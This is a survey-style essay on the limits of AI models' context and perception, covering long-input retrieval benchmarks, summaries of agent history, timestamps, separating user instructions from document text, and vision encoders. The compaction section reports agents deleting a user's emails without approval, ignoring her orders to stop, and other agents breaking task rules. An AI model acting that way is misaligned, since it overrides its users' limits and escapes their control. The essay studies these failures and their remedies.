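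Hoffman's group found this pattern in a simulation of foragers that collected cans. Each square held from 0 to 10 cans, and the foragers saw it as either red or green. Five cans earned the most points, 10, and the reward fell gradually to zero at 0 and 10 cans. After 500 generations of selection and mutation, the successful foragers saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans as one colour and everything between as the other. If all numbers are equally common, squares of the two colours are worth 0.5 and 6.6 points on average. Dividing the squares into 0 to 5 and 6 to 10 cans would give more accurate information about the number of cans, but the averages would be 4.8 and 3.8, so the colours would be little help in choosing a square.

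Berke and colleagues accept that selection acts only on fitness, but object that the simulations gave each animal a single goal. Suppose the frog also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water. It has to tell fresh water from salty, which its perception of "good" and "bad" water doesn't allow. The frog would have no problem if it could perceive salt one way when hungry and another when laying eggs, but perception is often inflexible. A stick looks the same whether a person wants firewood or a weapon. One set of perceptions has to serve every goal, and in Berke and colleagues' own simulations the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

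Berke and colleagues argue that an animal needs to know how useful a thing is for its current goal, and that it can't learn this from the thing's average usefulness over all goals. They are responding to a possible defence of the interface theory, that selection would favour perceptions of this average. Their response seems right, because water that is good for eggs and bad for feeding might have the same average usefulness as water that is mediocre for both.

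Changing needs raise a similar problem even for an animal with one goal. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* describes a case in which the ideal amount of some resource moves to 75 units. An animal whose perceptions suited the old ideal can't tell 75 units from 25, but one that perceives amounts in the right order, from less to more, can adapt. *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, by Angelucci et al., likewise presents a model with a more realistic environment, in which perception that preserves such relations wins in the long run.

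Both sides can be right about the cases they describe. Dalla Riva argues in *Between Interface and Truth* that selection preserves exactly the distinctions an animal's tasks require. For one task, these distinctions may be few and look nothing like an accurate picture of the world, but for many tasks they can add up to an accurate picture. This explains which situations an animal tells apart. It doesn't settle Hoffman's larger claim that even space and time may be features of our perception and not of the world, because an animal can tell two situations apart without perceiving either as it really is.

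A language model with fixed weights resembles Berke's animals more than Hoffman's, because the same network has to predict recipes, court rulings and computer code. Dalla Riva points out that the comparison no longer holds if developers adjust the weights separately for each task. Each copy is then trained for one narrow goal, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to keep distinctions that only the other tasks need.

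## The context window and what it leaves out

Training determines which distinctions a model can make, but the model can apply them only to what is in its context window. Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a trip and adds, "Don't book anything until I agree." Many pages of hotel listings later, the agent finds a good price. If the instruction has dropped out of the window and no later message repeats it, it is absent from the agent's input, as if the user had never given it. If the instruction is still there, the conflict between it and booking the hotel is implicit, because the agent has to connect the listing with a sentence it received much earlier. The agent may also book the room even though it can repeat the instruction when asked, much as a network can carry a feature that doesn't affect its answer.

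When a long task fills the context window, the program that runs the agent usually replaces the history with a summary. Anything the summary leaves out is absent from then on, even if nobody could have known at the time that it would matter.

### Finding a passage in a long input

A larger window lets the network take in more text, but the network still has to find the few passages that matter for the next token. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz et al., 2026) points out that training gives it little practice at finding them over long distances, because ordinary text rarely depends on something far back.

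*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that models used a passage less well when it was in the middle of the input than when it was near the beginning or the end. *General Decision Models* (2026) reported the same U-shaped pattern in tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a limited set of answers. Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4% when the supporting sentence was near the middle, even though the inputs were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

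Some models do much worse with longer inputs. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a reasoning task at different points in 64,000 tokens of text. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the tasks at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Repeating the task at the end of 8,000-token inputs raised accuracy to the level for tasks placed there, but this helped less at 64,000 tokens, so the cause of the failures remains unclear.

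The best models have nearly solved the simpler problem of finding a passage. In the MRCR test, a long conversation contains several near-identical requests, and the model has to reproduce its reply to one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that with eight such requests and 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96.3%. At half that length, GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes.

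### Questions that share no words with the answer

Finding a passage is harder when the question uses different words from the passage. The NoLiMa ("no literal matching") benchmark tests this. In one example described in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the relevant sentence, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

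Banerjee and colleagues adapted NoLiMa to texts of 10,000 to a million characters and asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, asking for citations raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points compared with asking only for the answer. The text was the same in both cases, so the models had been missing information they could use. Asking for citations made no difference on an easier test, where the relevant facts stood out and the models were already close to perfect.

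Models can also ignore a passage because they already have an answer. In another version of the test, a second sentence states the linking fact, such as what a dish contains, so the model doesn't have to recall it. GPT-5 cited this sentence 98.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.4%. A model may leave the sentence uncited because it already knew the fact, so a missing citation doesn't prove that the model overlooked it. But Banerjee and colleagues also made the second sentence contradict common knowledge, so that relying on memory gave the wrong answer. Accuracy then fell from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

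*MWE-ECL* (2026) more directly separates finding information from using it. It asks a model to retrieve something from earlier in the text, and also to make a choice that depends on that information when the nearby words suggest a different answer. Models that can retrieve the information don't always use it when choosing. This resembles an unused feature, although the evidence comes from the models' answers, not their internal activity.

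Many systems avoid long inputs by searching a collection and giving the model only the best matches, so the search program determines what the model doesn't see. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. The ten best matches included at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but all the facts for only 19%. A more capable model can't make up for the missing facts unless it already knows them or can search again.

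### Answers that depend on the whole input

A model can find every passage it looks for and still fail when the answer depends on many of them. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It compared recall, where the answer is written in the text, with state tracking, where the model has to work out the result of many changes. One task has 100 tables, each with three balls under five cups. The text lists random swaps of cups, and the model has to say where the balls on one table end up.

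Recall stayed fairly steady as the inputs got longer, while state tracking declined. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models had almost perfect recall at 512,000 tokens. But they often did no better than a simple guess on the cups task and two similar ones. Only about one swap in 100 concerns the table in question, so a short program could solve the task.

The rules of the test made it harder. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code and gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens. One Qwen model reached that limit while listing the 817th swap. Doubling the limit to 32,000 tokens helped little, but the text was up to 128,000 tokens long. An agent that can run code would probably do much better.

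Yen and colleagues tested whether models do better when a longer input gives them more examples to learn from. In one task, models predicted a chess player's next move from a record of earlier games. Some models improved at first with more examples, but most then got worse as the input grew. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) likewise found that accuracy falls with length even when the model has retrieved everything it needs.

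Task complexity matters as well as length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 inputs of at least 128,000 tokens. The models did well on several of the simplest tasks, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks became more complex.

A model also needs the whole input to recognise that a text does not contain something. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) includes questions about things the documents never mention. All 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens were less accurate overall at 128,000, and most invented answers more often. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

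The newest models still leave things out when they have to combine many documents. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, models summarise evidence from long, fragmented medical records for insurance and healthcare cases. A response passes if it is complete and nothing in it contradicts the record. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%. Omissions are a much bigger problem than false statements. The highest accuracy score is 98.9%, by GPT-6.2 Sol, but the highest completeness score is only 64.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. The benchmark doesn't compare long records with short ones, so some omissions may come from poor judgement about what a claims professional needs rather than the length of the records.

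### How agents shorten their history

An agent working for hours can produce far more text than fits in its window. The program that runs it keeps the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of actions such as reading a file. When these nearly fill the window, often at 90 to 95%, the program asks a model for a summary, discards the history and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the model does not receive discarded information in later steps.

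Even a small chance of losing something adds up over many summaries. If each summary keeps a clause with probability p, independently of the others, the clause survives n summaries with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 10, this is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so a clause that each summary is very likely to keep has a 40% chance of disappearing by the tenth. If an instruction has three such clauses and losses are independent, all three survive with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. To give a single clause a 95% chance of surviving ten summaries, each summary would have to keep it with probability 0.995.

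In practice, losses are often larger and not independent. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. Three rules barred the agents from copying the original, accessing the internet, and building on or around the original. Although the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted an average of 1.93.

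If each summary had independently dropped about 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, about 2.9 rules would have been missing by the tenth summary. The actual loss was smaller, which suggests that some rules are much more likely to be kept than others, partly because models differ so much in what they keep.

| Model | Average number of the three rules kept in a summary | Summaries keeping all three | Summaries keeping none |
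|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.49 | 57% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 10% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.27 | 1% | 80% |

These differences also affect the averages over time. The two GPT models usually went through many more summaries than Claude Opus 4.6, so they probably account for most of the later summaries. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 may therefore come from a change in which models were still being summarised rather than from further losses within each run.

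Losing the rules barely affected the agents' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the program summarised the history after 160,000 tokens or 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that the agents could reread their work, which was saved in files, while the rules were only in the conversation. Some agents broke the rules, but they began before the first summary, so losing the rules can't explain why they started.

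Salle and colleagues found a similar difference in 44 real coding sessions. The first summary kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. It lost 6% of those on what to build, but 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. A summary written to help an agent continue its task will naturally favour the task, and a restriction may seem irrelevant until the agent is about to break it.

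### When the instruction to wait disappears

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting her emails without permission. She had asked OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. According to Goldman (2026) in *Fortune*, this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Willison quotes her explanation that the agent "lost my original instruction". It kept going after she repeatedly told it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

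The explanation is plausible but rests on Yue's own account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told another user she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, unless they didn't reach the model while it was working. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails.

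In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b had to suggest deletions and wait for approval. After 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced the history, and the user sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before the summary, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

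The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). In the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction right after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction was an important cause but not the only one. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, and repeating the instruction did not correct that error.

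Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar effect across seven models and 1,323 trials. With compaction, the share of trials in which the agent broke a rule rose from 0% to 30%. Agents broke 38% of the rules that the summary had dropped and none that it had kept. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for general safety norms. This makes sense if a model learns the general norms in training and so doesn't need them in its window.

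Wang and colleagues also measured which instructions survive summarisation. They added 15 different constraints, one at a time, to conversations and agent histories of about 100,000 tokens and had several models summarise them. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the constraints. Summaries of shorter histories kept more, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set. Constraints near the end usually survived more often than those at the beginning, unlike the U-shape in question answering. Calling a constraint important helped, but in one comparison it raised the share kept only from 24% to 38%.

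This average probably understates how well summaries work in ordinary use, since the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied gave a much higher figure. Many of the histories joined unrelated or loosely related conversations, so a summary could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as finished. But Wang and colleagues also looked at constraints that were already part of real programming tasks, and none of the methods they tested kept more than 28.6% of those.

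The most effective remedy is to keep instructions separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message, copy any constraints to a separate list and attach that list to every summary. This preserved 90 to 95% of the constraints. Chen copied the rules into the window unchanged after each summary, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero.

Another approach is to keep the old text where the agent can look it up. In OpenAI's coding program Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier context windows, so it may still be able to find a detail missing from the notes. However, the agent has to suspect that something is missing before it can look for it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file, no model's score clearly improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

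### Time between messages

A model's input does not include the time between two messages unless a program adds it. The same reply produces the same tokens whether the user sends it after ten seconds or three days. This matters when an agent has checked a flight price and must decide whether to check it again.

A model has some indirect evidence of time while it is writing. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that at a steady speed, the number of tokens written is proportional to the time taken. At 50 tokens per second, 1,500 tokens take 30 seconds. But the model would have to know its speed, and it can't use this method while it waits for a user.

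If each message has a timestamp, the model can calculate how much time has passed, but it still has to judge whether the old information is out of date. Three days is long enough for a flight price to change, but usually not a street address. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which an agent must decide whether to use a tool again. The models often failed to account for the time between messages, either relying on old results for too long or repeating a check unnecessarily.

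*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents negotiated the terms of a job offer before a real deadline. Some were told the remaining time at every turn. These updates changed the outcomes, although the issues and incentives stayed the same, which suggests that the agents without updates weren't tracking the time well enough on their own.

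*ChronoState* (2026) feeds the elapsed time into the model as a number through a separate channel, instead of writing a timestamp in the prompt. This suits systems with a reliable clock, such as those that must track the age of sensor readings. Because the time isn't in the text, a summary can't shorten or omit it.

### Who wrote each passage

A context window usually mixes text from several sources, including the company that runs the service, the user, documents and other programs. The model receives it all as one sequence. Special tokens mark where a message from the company or the user begins and ends, but the tokens within it have the same embeddings as anywhere else. The model therefore has to infer who wrote a sentence from the markers and the sentence's position. If a user pastes an email into a message without saying so, only the wording can suggest that somebody else wrote it.

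A request from the user is an instruction, but the same words in a document are usually material to work on. If a user asks for a summary of a letter that ends "please reply by Friday", the model should mention the deadline, not write the reply.

A researcher can measure how well a model separates the user's instructions from the text of a document by placing the same harmless request in the instruction in one prompt and in the document in another. The model should carry out the first request and treat the second as text. If it carries out 95% of the requests in instructions and 30% of those in documents, the difference is 65 percentage points. The researcher needs both rates because a model that ignores every request would also ignore those in documents.

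*ASIDE* (2025) proposes marking every token with its role. The same word gets one embedding in an instruction and another in a document, so the network doesn't have to infer the role from a marker thousands of tokens earlier. The role is available from the first layer, but the network still has to learn to treat the two kinds of text differently. The test with paired requests can check whether it does.

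The method also requires the surrounding program to know each token's role when the text arrives. That is easy when instructions and documents arrive separately, but not when a user pastes one into the other. Compaction creates the same difficulty because a summary restates both the user's instructions and the documents in the model's own words. The separate list that Wang and colleagues used avoids this by taking constraints only from the user's messages, before any summary mixes them with other text.

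## Images and sound: what is encoded and what is used

A context window can hold images and recordings as well as text. When a model misses an object in an image, the detail may have been lost before reaching the language model, it may have arrived in a form the model couldn't use, or the model may have answered without using it.

### The tree outside the gym

Since 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic has run a livestream on which Claude models play Pokémon Red, a Nintendo game from the 1990s. A program called a harness gives the model screenshots and some text about the game, and presses the buttons the model chooses. To get into one of the game's gyms, the player has to find a small tree blocking the way and use a move called Cut on it. Getting in therefore depends on recognising that this tree, unlike most of the scenery, can be removed.

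*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, a set of notes by a regular viewer, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 walked past a tree in plain view while looking for an open path, then spotted it minutes later on the way back. Claude also spent about four days, or 8,000 reasoning steps, circling a gym. It knew that Cut was somehow involved in getting in, so it tried to cut through the roof. It gave up and went to another part of the game. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately.

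Claude's later success suggests that its vision encoder can represent the tree. It doesn't prove that the encoder did so the first time, because the tree was at a different place on the screen and may have fallen across different patches. The viewer suggests that the model's attention screens out whatever seems irrelevant to its current aim, much as people watching a basketball game can miss a person in a gorilla suit. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on watching the gameplay, without measurements of the model's internal activity.

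According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Opus 4.7, which finished the game in May 2026, could identify these trees but didn't reliably realise that it could cut them.

Viewers disagree about a similar obstacle late in the game, where the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. The post says Opus 4.6 failed there because it couldn't see the switches. A commenter objects that Opus 4.6 did notice an odd-looking tile, but took it for an item or a decoration and seldom thought to look for the switch before moving the boulders. If the commenter is right, the information had reached the model's written reasoning, and the mistake came afterwards.

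Newer models get past such obstacles with less help. ThePrint reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had completed Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, without maps or other information about the state of the game. The model had also learned from guides to the game, so the result doesn't test vision alone. The blogger qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, attributes half of Fable 5's fluency in FireRed to memorised walkthroughs. In one run, the model wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game showed it.

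### What the vision encoder keeps

Software can remove a detail before the vision encoder runs. For example, it might halve an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. A block of two black and two white pixels then becomes the same grey as a block that was already that shade, so a fine chequered pattern and a plain grey surface give the model the same input.

An image can be cut into patches without losing any information. The 588 values of a 14-by-14-pixel patch take 8 bits each, or 4,704 bits in all. An embedding of 4,096 numbers can hold that if each number carries slightly more than one bit. Training determines what an encoder keeps. Developers commonly train encoders to match pictures with captions, and a caption may mention a tree but seldom describes how it differs from the tree beside it.

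Further training can weaken an encoder. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) compares the original SigLIP encoder with the copy in LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which the developers had trained further together with a language model. The original did better on all six of the paper's tests, including marking out objects by category (59.1 versus 51.1) and matching parts of objects between two pictures (41.6 versus 36.9).

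Liu and colleagues also tested the representations of the image inside the language model. The best of these scored 54.6 and 46.1 on the same two tests, higher than the encoder output from which the language model had computed them. The language model can't have recovered details that the encoder had dropped, so it must have made the remaining information easier to extract. The encoder's lower scores may therefore mean that retraining made some details harder to extract without erasing them.

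### BabyVision

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tested visual skills that need little language or general knowledge. The benchmark has 388 items in 22 subclasses, such as following a tangled line, finding the odd one out among similar figures, and counting stacked blocks. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7% right, compared with 94.1% for 16 adults with university degrees. The table shows some of the tasks.

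| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe tangled lines | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Connect the ends of lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
| Find the different figure | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Count blocks in a 3D drawing | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| All 388 items | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

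Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the items to 80 children from one school. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

One proposed cause of such errors is a "verbalization bottleneck", in which models turn shapes into words and lose whatever words describe badly, such as the exact curve of an edge. In one puzzle, three crossing lines joined pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. A person could follow each line by eye, but Gemini described its route along each line in words, took a wrong turn at a crossing and swapped two of the bins.

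The models may well reason about images in words, but images enter them as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can represent a curve without naming it. The evidence that reasoning in words causes mistakes comes from the models' written reasoning, which can't show whether the words caused a mistake or described what the model had already misperceived.

Chen and colleagues had image generators answer by drawing instead of writing. The best generator scored 18.3% on 280 adapted items, and none solved a maze or connected any lines correctly. This shows that drawing the answer isn't enough to solve the problem, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because the models and the answer format were both different.

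The January scores are out of date. A June 2026 leaderboard by LLM Stats gives 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, a model with public weights. The developer's page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, shows that the model reached this score with Python, a programming language it can use to process the image. Without Python it scored 39.8%. Python raised the scores of all five models in the developer's comparison by 4 to 30.5 points, and the best reached 80.2%.

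A model that can run code can crop, enlarge or measure the image, so it no longer depends on one encoding of the whole image. The gains from running code therefore show that many of the missing details were still in the image file, but not whether the first encoding had dropped them, because Python can also do the counting and measuring that a model does badly by itself.

Newer models also have room to improve on Chartography, a test of reading specialised graphics such as contour maps and survival curves. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The questions also require professional knowledge, so not every error is a failure of vision.

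### Details that do not change the answer

Blurring part of an image is one way to find out whether an answer depends on it. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, did this with six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. For a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", a program located the spoon and blurred that region. Zhang then measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. If p(y) is the probability of token y with the clean image and q(y) its probability with the blurred one, the measure is

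Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is 0 if nothing changes. Zhang counted a model as insensitive on an item if the result was below 0.05. If the probability of "yes" fell from 90% to 82% and the rest went to "no", for example, the result would be about 0.025 with natural logarithms, so the item would count as insensitive.

Depending on the model and the benchmark, 40% to 97% of the items fell below the limit. For 83 items on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, Zhang trained probes on each model's vision encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' most probable answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the items. Zhang concludes that the encoders register the change but the language models do not pass it on.

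The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe can detect blur without detecting anything relevant to the question. If a blurred spoon still looks like a spoon, or the rest of the picture makes the answer clear, the model should give the same answer. On one benchmark of questions about objects, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on only 10.5% of the items in the least sensitive fifth. It made no mistakes in the most sensitive fifth, but on another benchmark it made more mistakes in the most sensitive fifth than in the least sensitive.

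Zhang also affected the result by picking items for which Qwen3-VL's output had barely changed. The two percentages aren't directly comparable either, because a probe that guesses between blurred and clean images is right half the time. A difference of 50 points could therefore arise even if the encoder encoded no information about the blur.

The study's clearest cases are six items on which three models gave the same kind of wrong answer, such as denying that a visible object was there. The models were more than 99% confident, and blurring the object made almost no difference. They answered these items without using the relevant part of the picture, but six chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

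Liu and colleagues compared a model's answers about artistic style with answers computed directly from its representations of the pictures. The model saw a picture and had to choose which of two others was in the same style. It was right 53.8% of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers then averaged the language model's internal representations of each picture and chose the option whose average was more similar to the first picture's. This method was right on 81.1% of the questions, and the model had answered incorrectly on some of these, which made up 33.3% of all questions.

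So the language model held enough information to do much better. But the researchers supplied the method of comparison, which the model would have had to carry out itself. In the terms used here, the answer was certainly implicit in the model's activity. This doesn't show whether the model ever worked it out and then failed to use it.

### Two ways to lose a comparison

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) addressed this question with six models from three families. Each item had two images. A mark in the first indicated a shape or a point, and the model had to say which of four labelled candidates in the second matched it. The vision encoder processed the images separately, so the comparison had to happen in the language model.

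In the simplest version, the matching shape was an exact copy. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, while a probe recovered the right answer 64% of the time from activity at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe had access only to that position, so it couldn't have compared the marked regions itself. The gap remained after correcting for the model's preference for particular letters.

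The researcher then removed the part of the activity that the probe was reading, or made it two or four times stronger. None of these edits changed the model's accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The feature therefore comes close to meeting the definition of unused, although the researcher edited only one layer at a time and the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Half of the task used squiggles that no word describes, and the other half used shapes with familiar names. The gap between probe and answer was almost the same for both. This counts against a lack of names (the verbalization bottleneck) as the cause of this failure.

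The models failed for a different reason when matching corresponding parts of different objects, such as the same ear on two different cats. The probe at the answer position did no better than the model's own output, so that position held no correct answers that the model failed to use. But comparing the marked regions in the image representations scored 14 to 26 points higher than the probe in the three models tested. The image representations contained the information, but it did not reach the position where the model answers.

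Zhaoning Zhang traced the comparison to 32 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that carry information from the first image to the second. Spreading their attention evenly over the first image, without changing the total, lowered accuracy on exact copies from 41.2% to 24.0%, about chance. It hardly affected the matching of different objects, which suggests the model wasn't using these heads for that task.

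Training only these heads on 2,000 examples, which changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on different objects from 43.0% to 71.2%. The vision encoder stayed the same, so its output must already have contained enough information for the higher score. The result is weaker evidence that these particular heads are important, because training an equal number of random heads in the same layers gave 67.7%, and spreading a similar number of trainable parameters across all layers gave 79.2%.

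### Encoding an image before the question

A person following one line through a tangle can look at the picture again with that line in mind. In most of these models, the vision encoder processes the picture without access to the question. If the picture also comes before the question in the context window, the language model's representations of the picture can't depend on the question either, because each position receives information only from earlier ones.

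An encoder that processes an image without the question as input works best when it keeps the information most questions require, such as which objects are present. Keeping the exact path of every line is useful less often. This could explain why the models tested in BabyVision were poor at tracing lines even though they could describe ordinary pictures well.

Liu and colleagues tested part of this idea by putting helpful text before the image. Adding the name of the object raised the score for matching its parts from 46.1 to 46.5. For night-time pictures of roads, text that described the scene raised a score for labelling the contents from 63.4 to 68.2, while the wrong description lowered it to 62.1. So the content of the text matters, but the text helped very little except with the night-time pictures. The encoder still ran without the text, so the text couldn't restore anything the encoder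 had dropped. The experiment therefore shows how much the language model gains from having the text before the image, but not how much the whole system would gain if the encoder used the text too.

In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for losses at a later stage, when a model puts an image into words. They had four models describe images in detail without seeing the question, then answer from their own descriptions without the image. Across 17 benchmarks, accuracy fell on average by only 0.1 to 3.4 points compared with answering from the image.

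This result suggests that putting the image into words isn't the main bottleneck on these benchmarks. They didn't include BabyVision, whose tasks seem much harder to solve from a description. The result doesn't rule out losses in the encoder, because a detail the encoder dropped would be missing from both the description and the direct answer.

### Dividing errors between perception and reasoning

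Yang and colleagues used such descriptions to separate two causes of error. In their method, Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA), they try two kinds of help on the questions that a model gets wrong.

In the perception test, a stronger model describes the image without seeing the question, and the original model tries again with this description. If it now succeeds, better information about the image was enough to correct the failure. In the reasoning test, the original model writes the description and the stronger model answers from it. If the stronger model succeeds, the description contained enough information and the original model had failed to reason from it. This result counts only if the stronger model can also answer from the image itself. The stronger models in the study were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

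If F is the set of failures, P the failures that a better description corrects and R those that a stronger reasoner corrects, PARA reports two shares:

perception share = |P| / |F|

reasoning share = |R| / |F|

The shares needn't add up to 100%. Some failures respond to both kinds of help and others to neither.

In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B had to find real GDP at the point where two curves cross on an economic graph. It misread the crossing and answered 500. After receiving GPT-5.6 Luna's description of the graph, it gave the correct answer, 400, so the failure counts towards the perception share.

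The table shows the percentage of each model's failures that each kind of help corrected.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-4B: better description | Qwen3-VL-4B: stronger reasoner | Gemma-3-27B: better description | Gemma-3-27B: stronger reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench (fine visual detail) | 42% | 13% | 35% | 16% |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 15% | 6% | 18% | 9% |
| MME (mixed visual tasks) | 38% | 47% | 79% | 51% |
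| MMMU (university subjects) | 46% | 57% | 47% | 54% |
| Average of 17 benchmarks | 43% | 36% | 48% | 36% |

The same benchmark can expose different weaknesses in different models. On MME, Qwen3-VL-4B gained more from a stronger reasoner, while Gemma-3-27B gained more from a better description. On MathVista, better descriptions helped all four models more than a stronger reasoner did, even though the benchmark seems to test reasoning. However, about 82% of Qwen3-VL-4B's failures on MathVista persisted with either kind of help, so most of them remain unexplained.

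PARA probably makes perception look somewhat more important than it is. The original model gets up to four new attempts, one for each combination of two descriptions with or without the image, and one success is enough. The reasoning test allows only two attempts and adds a condition. On a question with four options, a model that guessed independently would be right at least once 68% of the time in four attempts and 44% of the time in two. Some of the corrections are likely to be luck, although real attempts aren't independent guesses.

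Yang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved models less on benchmarks where perception explained more of the failures. Rewarding correct answers gives a model only indirect guidance about where in the image to look.

### Matching explanations to failures

PARA's perception share covers several of the problems described above. A better description can supply a detail that rescaling or the encoder removed, or state one that the encoder kept but the language model didn't use. The copied shapes could therefore count as a perception failure under PARA, even though the right answer was readable just before the model responded.

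Loss of information in the encoder best explains errors that remain after further training of the language model but disappear when the model receives an enlarged part of the image. It is a plausible cause of the trouble with nearly identical figures in BabyVision, but the scores alone can't establish this. It can't explain the errors in matching different objects, which Zhaoning Zhang corrected without changing the encoder. Those errors are consistent with a language model that hadn't learned to make the comparison. With exact copies, the language model made the comparison but didn't use the result.

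Reasoning explains failures where the model has already described the relevant object correctly, as Opus 4.6 may have done with the floor switches. The tree seems to involve more than one problem. Opus 4.5's success on the way back suggests that it had earlier failed to use something it could recognise, while Opus 4.7 could identify the tree but didn't connect it with the move that removes it.

### Tone of voice

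A plain transcript of speech omits tone, stress and most pauses. Depending on which word the speaker stresses, "I didn't ask Anna to pay" can imply that somebody else asked her, that I asked another person, or that I asked her to do something other than pay. The transcript is the same each time, so a model reading it can't tell which meaning was intended unless the rest of the conversation makes it clear or the transcription program adds a note.

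Direct audio input can keep these differences, but only if the audio encoder has learned to represent them. Training an encoder solely to produce transcripts does little to teach it these differences, because it can treat an angry "Fine" and a warm one alike without increasing its training loss. It may still encode some information about tone that helps with transcription, such as the rising pitch that distinguishes a question from a statement.

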